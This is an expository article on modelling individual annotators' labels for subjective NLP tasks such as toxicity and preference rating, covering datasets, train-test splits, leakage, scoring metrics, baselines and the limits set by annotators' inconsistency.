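# Using language models to predict how individual annotators label subjective content

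## What it means to predict one annotator's label

Content filters and chatbots learn partly from texts that people have labelled. An annotator, also called a rater, reads a text and answers a question about it, such as whether a comment is toxic or which of two chatbot replies is better. People often disagree on such questions, so dataset builders tend to ask several annotators about each text and keep the majority answer. Some researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, instead keep every answer and build models that predict how each annotator will answer.

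The task is to predict $y$, the label that annotator $a$ gives to item $x$. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as predicting "how different humans will rate text". *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) sets out the data as a grid with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. Each filled cell holds a label, but most cells are empty because each annotator labels only some of the items. Predicting an individual label means filling in one cell. In one of that paper's datasets, 18 annotators labeled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab between them, and each post received at least three labels for hate speech.

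The model may receive only an ID number for $a$, or it may receive $a$'s age and country, or labels that $a$ gave earlier. A text-only baseline receives only the item, so it has to return the same answer for every annotator.

### Majority, soft and individual labels

Most models of human labels aim at something coarser than a single cell. The majority label is the label that most annotators gave to an item. The soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer, without any record of who chose what. If $A_x$ is the set of annotators who labelled $x$, and $y_a(x)$ is the individual label from annotator $a$, then the soft label gives answer $k$ the weight

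$$s_k(x) = \frac{|\{a \in A_x : y_a(x) = k\}|}{|A_x|}$$

and the majority label is the answer with the largest weight.

Suppose five raters, A to E, read two comments. Comment 1 mocks immigrants and comment 2 mocks churchgoers.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | toxic | toxic | toxic | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | 0.6 toxic, 0.4 not |
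| Comment 2 | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | 0.6 toxic, 0.4 not |

Both comments split the raters 3 to 2, so they have the same majority label and the same soft label, but only C gave the same answer twice. A model given the exact soft labels but no information about the raters could do no better than answer "toxic" every time, which is right in six of the ten cells. It would need information about the raters to get the other four right.

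The grid also shows that A and B vote together, as do D and E, across items. The soft labels can't show this pattern, because any of the ten possible pairs of dissenters would have produced the same 0.6. You can compute the soft label and the majority label from the individual labels, but you can't work out from the shares who chose which label.

The 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, a series of public contests on shared data, had one task for predicting soft labels and another for predicting individual labels (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). In one item, four annotators rated how close the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" come to being paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which is more than two points from every answer. Two teams predicted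 each annotator's label first, then combined those predictions to get their soft labels.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, also lists models that make one prediction per group of annotators, such as an age band. Xu and Jurgens see the field moving from consensus labels to individuals, then to groups and whole distributions.

### From majority voting to perspectivism

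The idea that disagreement is error is older than crowdsourcing. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a statistical method that estimates a hidden true label for each item and each annotator's error rates. The method treats any difference between an annotator's label and the estimated true label as the annotator's error, because its model includes no other explanation for the difference.

Cheap labels then made voting routine. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, bought 21,690 labels for about 26 US dollars on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and combined them by averaging or majority vote. The combined labels were accurate for questions with a definite answer. The combined vote of ten workers on which sense of "president" a passage used matched the official answer in 176 of 177 cases, and the official answer was wrong in the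 other. On rating the emotions in news headlines, it took an average of four non-experts to match one expert.

When experts rated headlines for anger, one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other experts' at only 0.46. Snow and colleagues treated averaging as a way to get a better label, which was reasonable for their purpose. But we would also expect a correlation this low if experts simply react differently to the same headline.

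Majority voting persisted for two reasons. It is the fastest and cheapest way to get the single label per item that the usual training and scoring methods require. Dataset builders also judged a dataset by how often its annotators agreed, so removing disagreement made the data look better. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) criticized the assumptions behind both reasons, listing "one truth" and "disagreement is bad" among seven myths of annotation. In its medical text examples, workers agreed completely that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses a "treats" relation. They disagreed about a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT served to control the insects that carry typhus. Their disagreement was a fair measure of how unclear the second sentence is.

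Aroyo and Welty, however, treated disagreement as information mostly about the sentence and less about the person. Their scheme classified workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and with every other worker, so it would have excluded a lone dissenter with a coherent view.

Perspectivism goes further, holding that differing labels on subjective items can all be valid and that datasets should keep them. The standard statement of this view is Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, which they first circulated in an extended version in September 2021. In their weak form of perspectivism, builders should collect many labels per item, even if a vote later reduces them to one. Predicting individual labels belongs to the strong form, which keeps the separate labels through training and testing. They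 also argue that the majority can represent almost nobody. In a radiology study they cite, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and no radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that annotators' views cannot all be right. The Learning With Disagreements contests began in 2021, turned to subjective matters such as misogyny and offensiveness in 2023, and added the prediction of individual annotators' labels in 2025. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 37 publications. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) sums up earlier studies as showing that models of individual annotators predict the majority label about as well as majority-vote baselines, and sometimes better.

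Aggregating annotators' labels remains common despite the arguments against it. Plank (2022) called aggregation the most widely adopted solution to annotator disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and still describes majority voting as standard.

### Which disagreement is worth predicting

A perspectivist can accept that some odd labels don't express a point of view. Annotators differ because they make mistakes, because the instructions leave room for different readings, and because they hold different values. Published taxonomies divide the causes differently, usually with a separate category for ambiguous text. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) divide disagreement into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and find that subjectivity is the main reason for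 disagreement in offensive-language data.

Mistakes such as misclicks and lapses of attention are common enough to matter. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four NLP tasks. Some of that inconsistency may be real uncertainty, but it still limits how accurate any predictor can be. If a person who answers the same yes-or-no question twice gives different answers a quarter of the time, and the two answers are independent, even a perfect model of that person will get between 15% and 25% of the labels wrong. The error rate is 15% if the inconsistency is spread evenly across items, and rises to 25% if it occurs only on items where the person is equally likely to give either answer.

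One way to catch labelling mistakes is to have annotators review their own labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one follows from the other, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, including their own. A label is probably an error if the annotator who gave it now rejects it, and probably not if that annotator still defends it, even if nobody else chose it.

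Unclear instructions are harder to see in the finished data. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| What the group received | Agreement between annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
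|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The annotators given the short definition answered a question that sounds factual, but they agreed with each other no more than the annotators who reported their feelings. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, so Röttger and colleagues suggest that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. This should worry dataset builders, because they cannot tell from such data whether a dissenting label reflects the annotator's opinion of the post or their reading of the word "criteria".

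Aroyo and Welty would object to tightening the guidelines. In their experience, tighter guidelines remove disagreement but don't improve the labels, because annotators end up making choices they do not believe in. Whether they help depends on what the labels are for. A platform that enforces a written policy needs annotators who apply it, and the detailed guidelines achieved that. But a kappa of 0.78 is very little help to someone who wants to know what people find hateful.

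Perspectivists mainly want to keep disagreements that come from differing values. *Dealing with Disagreements* cites a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists disagreed systematically with crowd workers about hate speech. Munir and colleagues describe a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, where community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Some of the differences in this category are closer to preferences than values. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined by hand why annotators preferred different chatbot replies and found reasons that included length, formatting, personal taste and whether the chatbot should have refused.

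A sensible test of whether a label reflects an annotator's view is whether they would stand by it after understanding the question and looking again. Labels that differ because annotators hold different values pass this test, but mistakes do not. A better instruction would remove most misreadings, so a model that reproduces them has learned about the annotation form rather than the person's view of the content. Predictability is a poor substitute for this test, because a rater who clicks "safe" on everything to finish the batch is the easiest to predict, yet those labels express no opinion. Pay can also hide real differences, since Munir and colleagues report that workers on paid platforms hold back unusual judgments for fear of losing payment.

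No method yet sorts the three sources reliably. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, say that annotators' explanations help but are not enough to tell the sources apart. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework that separates, among other things, the difficulty of the item, the bias of the annotator and passing noise, and that checks whether a task fits one shared truth or a separate truth for each person. Preference data has a rough estimate. Xu and colleagues report that over 30% of examples in two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that is right, the labels that a majority vote discards in these datasets are mostly real preferences.

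### What the predictions are for

A company that moderates comments usually wants one rule applied the same way to everyone, and Röttger and colleagues are right that this is legitimate. Individual predictions can still show whose judgments the rule goes against. Suppose 60% of raters agree with the rule on every comment. The dissenters may change from comment to comment, as in the table of two comments, or they may be the same two people every time. The soft labels are identical in both cases, but only in the second can those two people complain that the rule always goes against them. The choice of annotators also matters. Munir and colleagues cite a system that predicts the votes of a chosen jury of annotators, in which changing the jury's composition altered 14% of toxicity classifications. Predicted votes can also be used to flag comments for manual review, since raters would probably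 disagree about a comment with a wide predicted split.

Personalised filtering uses each person's predicted label directly, without a vote. If the model can predict that D minds comment 2 but not comment 1, the system can hide comment 2 from D and leave comment 1 in place. A good estimate of public opinion is only a fallback for users the system has no data on yet.

Differences between annotators matter more in safety and preference data, because developers use these data to shape how a chatbot behaves towards everyone. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per example or merge several into one consensus label. Some developers replace annotators with a language-model judge, a large language model that is prompted with an item and a question and returns the label a human would otherwise supply. Judges are used because they are cheaper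 than people and can label far more items, but they can narrow the range of views further because a judge normally returns one answer per item.

Predicting one answer per item hides disagreement, just as a majority label does. Xu and colleagues observe that judges often have to name a single winning reply even where people's preferences diverge, and Xu and Jurgens warn that language models' judgments compress human disagreement. A single decision may still be necessary. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions. Individual predictions would allow something similar for training data, through a simulated panel, a set of model predictions that each stand for one annotator. Researchers can test the idea on datasets such as DICES, for which Aroyo and colleagues recruited a deliberately varied pool of raters to judge the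 safety of chatbot conversations. The panel is useful only if it correctly predicts the dissenters' labels as well as the majority vote. In the example of the two comments, the dissenters' labels are the four cells that a text-only model misses.

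## Choosing a dataset and deciding what to hold out

A model that predicts individual labels needs training data in which each annotator keeps the same ID across items. Five labels beside every comment are not enough, because the first label in each row may come from a different person. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (*SemEval-2023 Task 11*, 2023) released the data for that year's Learning With Disagreements contest in a convenient format, with each item's separate labels next to a matching list of annotator IDs.

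Each annotator also needs to have labelled a fair number of items. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) trained models on roughly 3,000 subsets of seven datasets. Performance correlated more strongly with the number of labels per annotator than with the number of annotators or items, and on most datasets the gains levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per annotator. Within a given dataset, however, Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that models do worse on people who label less. Some of each person's labels must also be held out for testing. A 20% test set contains only ten labels from someone who labelled 50 items, so each one changes that person's accuracy by ten percentage points.

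Overlap between annotators is easier to overlook. If two people never label the same item, a strict annotator looks just like a relaxed one who happened to get nastier comments. The model behind the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, from Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, makes the problem precise. In simplified form, the log-odds that annotator $a$ gives comment $x$ answer $k$ and not the next milder answer are

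$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_x - \alpha_a - c_k$$

where $\theta_x$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\alpha_a$ is how high the annotator sets the bar for calling something hateful, and $c_k$ depends only on the question and the answer. Suppose two groups of annotators share no comments. You can add 1 to $\theta$ for every comment that one group read, and 1 to $\alpha$ for everyone in that group, without changing a single prediction. The data cannot tell you which version is true.

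Kennedy and colleagues designed their dataset so that shared comments linked all the annotators. Each annotator got 20 comments that also went to other annotators in varying combinations, plus six from a shared reference set. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues instead gave each set of 20 comments to one group of five people. The people in a group therefore had no comments in common with anyone outside it, unless one of them took the survey again.

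Ideally, a dataset also records annotators' attributes and the reasons for their labels. An ID is enough to recognise a known annotator, but predicting a new annotator's labels requires other information, such as age, country or a few earlier labels. Reasons help show what a label means. In the Kumar data, anyone who found a comment at least slightly toxic also ticked categories such as insult, threat or profanity. Of the comments that all five raters called toxic, only 0.4% got identical categories from all five. *Towards Multi-Perspective NLP Systems* (Muscato, 2025) proposes collecting explanations in annotators' own words, which would reveal more than tick-boxes.

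### Five toxicity and offensiveness datasets

Three more datasets are worth comparing with these two. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, whose annotators match the US population by sex, age and race. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited annotators in 21 countries and gave them a 36-statement questionnaire about moral values. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) introduces MD-Agreement, a set of tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. The figures for Measuring Hate Speech come from Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, which describes the public release.

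| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | Labels per annotator | Annotator information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness part | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 on average | 50 | Gender, race, age, education |
| D3CODE | 4,554 | 4,309 | At least 24 | 40 | Country, gender, age, moral values |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 | 7,912 | 3.4 on average | 17 on average | Demographics |
| Kumar toxicity data | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 | 31 on average | Demographics, politics, religion, experience of harassment |
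| MD-Agreement | 10,753 | 819 | 5 | 66 on average | ID only |

Some of these averages are misleading. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), each of the 70 reference comments in Measuring Hate Speech has more than 200 annotations, which would leave about three for each of the other comments. In MD-Agreement, the mean number of labels per annotator is 66 but the standard deviation is 144, so a few workers must have labelled hundreds of tweets, and most workers probably labelled far fewer than the mean. Each survey in the Kumar data had 20 comments, so an average of 31 comments per annotator means that some people took more than one survey.

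In all five datasets, the typical annotator gave fewer than about 200 labels. Annotators also have few items in common. If Pei and Jurgens assigned comments at random, two POPQUORN annotators with 50 comments each out of 1,500 would share fewer than two on average. A method that looks for annotators with similar views would therefore have very little evidence to use. Safety datasets such as DICES, where every rater judges the same few hundred conversations, have much better overlap but cover far fewer items.

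### Three ways to hold out labels

A good test score means different things depending on which cells of the item-by-annotator grid you hide from the model.

An instance split holds out all the labels for some items, while the annotators still appear in training. It tests whether a model can predict how a known person will react to new content, as a personalised filter has to do. An annotator split holds out all the labels from some annotators, to test whether the model can predict the labels of someone it has never seen. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses both splits under these names. Other papers use different names. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) has an "annotation split", in which the test annotators also appear in training, and the name is easy to misread as "annotator split".

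Holding out random cells from the annotator-by-item grid leaves some labels for every annotator and every item. The model then has to predict how an annotator would have labelled an item that other people have already labelled. A dataset builder needs these predictions to fill gaps in a partly labelled grid.

A small grid shows how much the choice matters. Four annotators, P to S, have labelled four comments.

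| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1: a threat | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Comment 2: a question about buses | not | not | not | not |
| Comment 3: a crude joke about priests | toxic | not | not | not |
| Comment 4: a crude joke about lawyers | toxic | not | not | not |

Two very simple models predict labels without reading the text. The lookup model gives the answer that most training annotators gave to the same comment. The habit model gives the annotator's own most common answer in training. If the lookup model has no training labels for the comment, or the habit model has none from the annotator, it gives the most common answer in the whole training set.

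| Held out | Lookup model | Habit model |
|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 (instance split) | 0 of 4 right | 1 of 4 right |
| Comment 4 (instance split) | 3 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
| Annotator S (annotator split) | 4 of 4 right | 3 of 4 right |
| Annotator P (annotator split) | 2 of 4 right | 1 of 4 right |

The habit model gets every label right for comment 4, including P's dissent, which no text-only baseline could do. But it gets only one label right when P is the unseen annotator. The lookup model gets no labels right for comment 1 and every label right for S, although it uses no information about S or about language. It succeeds on S because the training data includes the labels that P, Q and R gave to the same comments.

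If you want to test a model on new people and new content, training it on other people's labels for the test comments is leakage. This can easily happen, since the annotator split that Orlikowski and colleagues use allows the same text to appear in both training and test data. A text-only baseline can then learn each comment's usual label, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new comment. If the goal is instead to fill in missing labels in a grid of annotators and comments, other people's labels are legitimate evidence because the builder will have them.

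Orlikowski and colleagues found that annotator IDs helped larger, fine-tuned language models predict labels from annotators seen in training, but not from new ones. In *You Are What You Annotate*, a text-only model correctly predicted 74.9% of MD-Agreement labels from unseen annotators, while versions with learned annotator representations predicted between 73.6% and 74.2%.

The cleanest protection against leakage is to hold out items and annotators together, and test only on labels where both are new. In an evenly filled grid of annotators and items, holding out 20% of each leaves 4% of the labels for testing and 64% for training, and the other 32% go unused. The Kumar data is divided into blocks of five people and 20 comments, so holding out a whole block makes both new without leaving any labels unused, as long as nobody in the block took another survey.

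To hold out random cells, Lowmanstone and colleagues shuffle all the labels and first reserve enough for training to cover every item and every annotator. They then take 5% of the labels for testing, starting from the end of the shuffled list, and return the rest to training. An annotator with only one label therefore never appears in the test set, and annotators with few labels rarely do.

Shrinking a dataset before splitting it can do more damage. To save computing time, Lowmanstone and colleagues sample up to 10,000 texts and 500 annotators independently of each other. Applied to the public release of Measuring Hate Speech, this would keep about 2,200 of 135,556 labels, or roughly four per annotator. Sampling annotators and keeping everything they labelled would be better.

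### How collection changes the disagreement that remains

Researchers who study disagreement usually select items that are likely to produce it. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues ran five classifiers over 400,000 tweets. The classifiers agreed unanimously on about 92% and split 3 to 2 on only 3%, but the researchers sent equal numbers of unanimous, 4-to-1 and 3-to-2 tweets to human annotators. The humans were unanimous on 42% of the final set and split 3 to 2 on 28%. Given those shares, a model that predicted every tweet's majority label would get about 83% of the individual labels right. It would probably do better on randomly chosen tweets, leaving less room for a model of individual annotators to improve on it.

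The other datasets also overrepresent contentious comments. Kumar and colleagues took half their comments from the range of automatic toxicity scores where pilot raters agreed least. Davani and colleagues chose half of theirs for likely disagreement and another 40% because they mentioned particular social groups. Annotators from different regions disagreed most about the comments that mentioned these groups. Kennedy and colleagues also oversampled but gave every comment some chance of selection, so users can reweight the results to match the original pool.

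The wording of the task matters too. POPQUORN had annotators rate how offensive they personally found a comment. In D3CODE, half the annotators saw a definition of extremely offensive language and half relied on their own, so two annotators may disagree only because their instructions differed. Kumar and colleagues chose the word "toxic" after a pilot in which people read it more broadly than "hateful" or "offensive". The broader word captures more kinds of harm, but some of the resulting disagreement is probably about what the word means.

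Quality filters are the hardest to judge because some, like Aroyo and Welty's, can remove dissenters along with careless workers. For MD-Agreement, three expert linguists labelled a pool of tweets, and the tweets they agreed on became test questions. The dataset excludes all labels from workers who got fewer than 70% of these questions right, and any tweets then left with fewer than five labels.

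*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) removed annotators who rushed, those with extreme severity, and those whose answers fitted the statistical model badly. That model gives each person a single severity for all topics, so someone who is strict about religion and relaxed about politics could fit it badly despite having a coherent view. Together, the filters cut the number of annotators from 11,143 to 8,472. Some of the quarter removed were surely careless, but a perspectivist would want to keep the extreme raters.

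D3CODE has nearly the opposite weakness, because its five control questions are all plainly inoffensive and a person who clicks "not offensive at all" on everything passes. Kumar and colleagues asked participants at the end to recall which term the survey had used. This is a modest test of attention, but passing it does not depend on a person's opinion of any comment.

### A checklist for accepting a dataset

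- Confirm that annotator IDs persist across items and do not just number the labels within each item.
- Look at the median number of labels per annotator as well as the mean, and count how many of each person's labels would land in the test set.
- Count the items that pairs of annotators share, and check that the grid forms one connected network.
- Choose the split that matches the intended use. For an annotator split, make sure there is something to tell the model about a stranger. MD-Agreement offers only earlier labels.
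- Merge duplicate texts before splitting, then run the lookup model. If it scores well, other people's labels for the test items are in the training data.
- Read the exact question and instructions, and record which version each annotator saw.
- Find out how the builders chose the items, and whether weights exist to undo the oversampling.
- Find out whom the quality filters removed. Reject the dataset for studying dissent if they removed people mainly for disagreeing and the original labels are unavailable.

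## Scoring the predictions and choosing baselines

There are several ways to score a prediction against a held-out label, and they can rank the same models in different orders. The most familiar is accuracy. If $T_a$ is the set of test items that annotator $a$ labelled, and $\hat{y}_a(x)$ is the model's prediction for item $x$, the accuracy for that annotator is

$$\text{Acc}_a = \frac{1}{|T_a|}\sum_{x \in T_a} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_a(x) = y_a(x)]$$

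where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. You can average this figure over annotators, which counts each person equally, or pool all the labels, which gives most weight to whoever labelled most. Suppose one worker supplied 900 test labels and ten others supplied 10 each. A model that gets 90% of the busy worker's labels right and half of everyone else's has a pooled accuracy of 86%, but an average over annotators of only 54%. For a personalised filter or a simulated panel, the average over annotators is the relevant figure.

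Accuracy is also too kind to models that ignore rare answers. A rater who calls 10 of 100 comments toxic is easy to predict with 90% accuracy, since "not toxic" every time will do it. Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each answer separately and averaging over the $K$ possible answers:

$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

Here $TP_k$ is the number of items where the model and the annotator both chose $k$, $FP_k$ the number where only the model did, and $FN_k$ the number where only the annotator did. The model that always answers "not toxic" has an F1 of 0.95 for "not toxic" and 0 for "toxic", so its macro F1 is 0.47. Macro F1 can be undefined when each annotator has few labels. If an annotator has no toxic labels in the test set and the model predicts none, the F1 for "toxic" is 0 divided by 0, and the result depends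 on what value the software substitutes.

On ordered scales, small errors should be penalized less than large ones. Mean absolute error averages $|\hat{y}_a(x) - y_a(x)|$, and mean squared error averages the square of that difference, which gives more weight to large errors. Both favor cautious predictions in the middle of the scale. For the two questions about aliens, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 1.25, which was far from every annotator's rating. It also helps to report how often the model predicts the exact rating.

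Log loss scores the probabilities behind the answers. If the model gives probability $p(y_a(x) \mid x, a)$ to the label that the annotator actually chose, then

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,x)} \log_2 p(y_a(x) \mid x, a)$$

over all $N$ test labels. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A 50% probability on the right label costs 1 bit and a 90% probability costs 0.15 bits, but a model that puts 90% on the wrong one of two labels pays 3.3 bits. Log loss is the best of these measures for detecting weak knowledge about a person, though it requires a model that outputs usable probabilities.

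### Baselines

A score means little until you know what a much simpler method would get. Any claim to predict individuals should beat three baselines.

The text-only baseline should be the same model, trained on the same labels, without the annotator information. If the two models also differ in size or training data, nobody can tell what produced the improvement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes the most commonly used baseline as majority vote, a classifier that learns to predict each item's majority label. This classifier is also text-only, because it predicts that label from the item's words.

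Copying the item's actual majority label, as the lookup model does, is usually a much harder baseline to beat, but a filter could not use it on a new comment, which has no labels yet. The majority count should exclude the annotator's own vote. In MD-Agreement, the majority of all five annotators matches individual labels 83% of the time. This falls to about 74% when the majority is taken from the other four annotators, with ties broken at random, because each person's vote helps decide the result in a 3-to-2 split.

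The third baseline, the habit model from the grid of four comments, always predicts the annotator's most frequent label in the training data. It works well for annotators who call nearly everything safe or nearly everything toxic.

A model can beat the text-only baseline by learning only which annotators are strict. To test whether it has learned anything more specific, you could give the text-only model one adjustable threshold per annotator, like the severity term in the Measuring Hate Speech model. A model that beats this version has probably learned which kinds of content each annotator objects to.

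### Why deviation items decide the matter

Even a model that beats all three baselines may get most of its score from items on which all annotators agree. Predicting those labels requires no knowledge of the individual annotator. The informative cases are deviation items, where the annotator's label differs from the majority label.

Suppose an annotator gives yes-or-no labels to 100 items and departs from the majority on 20 of them.

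| Method | Right on the other 80 | Right on the 20 deviation items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the majority | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Personal model | 70 | 8 | 78% |
| Toss a coin (expected result) | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Always oppose the majority | 0 | 20 | 20% |

Copying the majority gives the highest accuracy but gets every deviation item wrong. The personal model scores two points lower, but it is the only method in the table that separates this annotator's dissents from their agreements better than chance. It predicted dissent 18 times and was right 8 times (44%), while the annotator dissents on only 20% of items. Picking 18 items at random would find between three and four dissents on average, and would find eight or more less than 1% of the time.

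Accuracy on deviation items is misleading on its own because a coin flip gets more of them right than the personal model does, and always predicting the opposite of the majority label gets them all right. A fair report gives accuracy on both deviation and non-deviation items, or gives both the share of dissents that the model found and the share of its predicted dissents that were real.

Maximising accuracy also means ignoring the personal model's predictions of dissent. Those predictions are right 44% of the time, so the annotator is still more likely to agree with the majority. Answering with the majority on all 100 items would score 80%, the same as if the model had learned nothing about the annotator.

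### Usable information

Log loss can reflect improvements that accuracy misses. In the same example, a forecaster who knows only that the annotator dissents 20% of the time has a log loss of 0.72 bits per label. One who raises the probability of dissent to 44% on the 18 flagged items and lowers it to 15% on the other 82 has a log loss of 0.67 bits. The flags therefore reduce log loss by about 0.05 bits per label. Most of the gain comes from the deviation items, where it averages 0.19 bits, compared with 0.02 bits on the rest.

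Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use this kind of difference to compare ways of describing an annotator. They call it predictive V-information, where $\mathcal{V}$ stands for the family of models that may use the information. For annotator information $A$, items $X$ and labels $Y$,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, A)$$

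The term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest expected log loss any model in the family can reach from the item alone, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, A)$ is the lowest it can reach with the annotator information added. To estimate the difference, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a language model on items with a description of the annotator, and another copy on the items alone. They then subtract the first copy's log loss from the second's, measuring both on labels from annotators whom neither copy saw in training.

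*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses encryption to illustrate the difference between the information in an input and the information a model can use. An encrypted sentence contains the same information as the original, but a model that cannot decrypt it will predict its sentiment no better than chance. Similarly, an annotator ID is useless to a model that never saw it in training.

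Raters A to E split 3 to 2 on both comments, so a text-only model that outputs the exact soft labels has a log loss of 0.97 bits per label. A model that gave each rater's actual label a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, so annotator information could reduce the loss by up to 0.97 bits per label. On a comment that all five call toxic, the text-only model's loss would already be zero. Annotator descriptions, however good, will therefore add little usable information on a dataset with little disagreement.

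Subtracting one loss from the other also reduces the effect of leakage. When DICES is split by annotator, every test conversation also appears in the training data, but this helps both copies of the model, so the benefit largely cancels out. It does not cancel exactly, because a model that has learned how people disagree about a conversation may make better use of the annotator information.

Overconfidence can distort the estimate of usable information. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models for ten passes over a dataset, usable information fell to its lowest point while accuracy had dropped only slightly, because the models became less sure of correct answers well before they started giving wrong ones. An overtrained model can therefore make useful annotator information look useless, or produce a negative estimate when the true value is never below zero. Sorensen and colleagues train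 for a single pass to avoid overconfident probabilities.

### The ceiling set by people's inconsistency

No model can predict labels perfectly if people do not give the same label twice. Suppose an annotator has a stable opinion about every item, and each yes-or-no label matches that opinion with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labels for the same item agree if both match the opinion or both miss it, so the repeat rate is

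$$r = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}$$

for $p$ of at least one half. If the annotator repeats a label 82% of the time, the square root is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.9. Even a model with perfect access to the stable opinion would be right 90% of the time.

If the annotator slips only on items they are undecided about, the ceiling falls to 82%, the same as the repeat rate. The true ceiling is probably somewhere in between, since people hesitate more over some comments than others.

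The ceiling is much lower on deviation items, because a slip often looks like dissent. The annotator in the earlier example departs from the majority on 20 of 100 items. If 10% of their labels are slips, spread evenly, their stable opinion must differ from the majority on 12.5 items on average. They would slip on about one of those and appear to agree, leaving about 11 real dissents. The other 9 or so visible dissents would be slips on items where they share the majority view. A perfect model of the person's opinions would get only about 11 of the 20 deviation items right, which makes the personal model's 8 look fairly good.

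Researchers rarely measure repeat labelling. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of NLP research report it. Most interviewees in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) did not measure it, although one participant called it "low-hanging fruit" for checking an annotator's quality.

The inconsistency rate of about 25% that Xu and Jurgens cite comes from an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later.

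| Task | Same label as the person's own earlier one | Same label as another annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

On offensive-language items from MD-Agreement, people matched their own earlier labels only six points more often than they matched a stranger's. The repeat rates would probably be higher across a whole dataset, because the researchers chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed.

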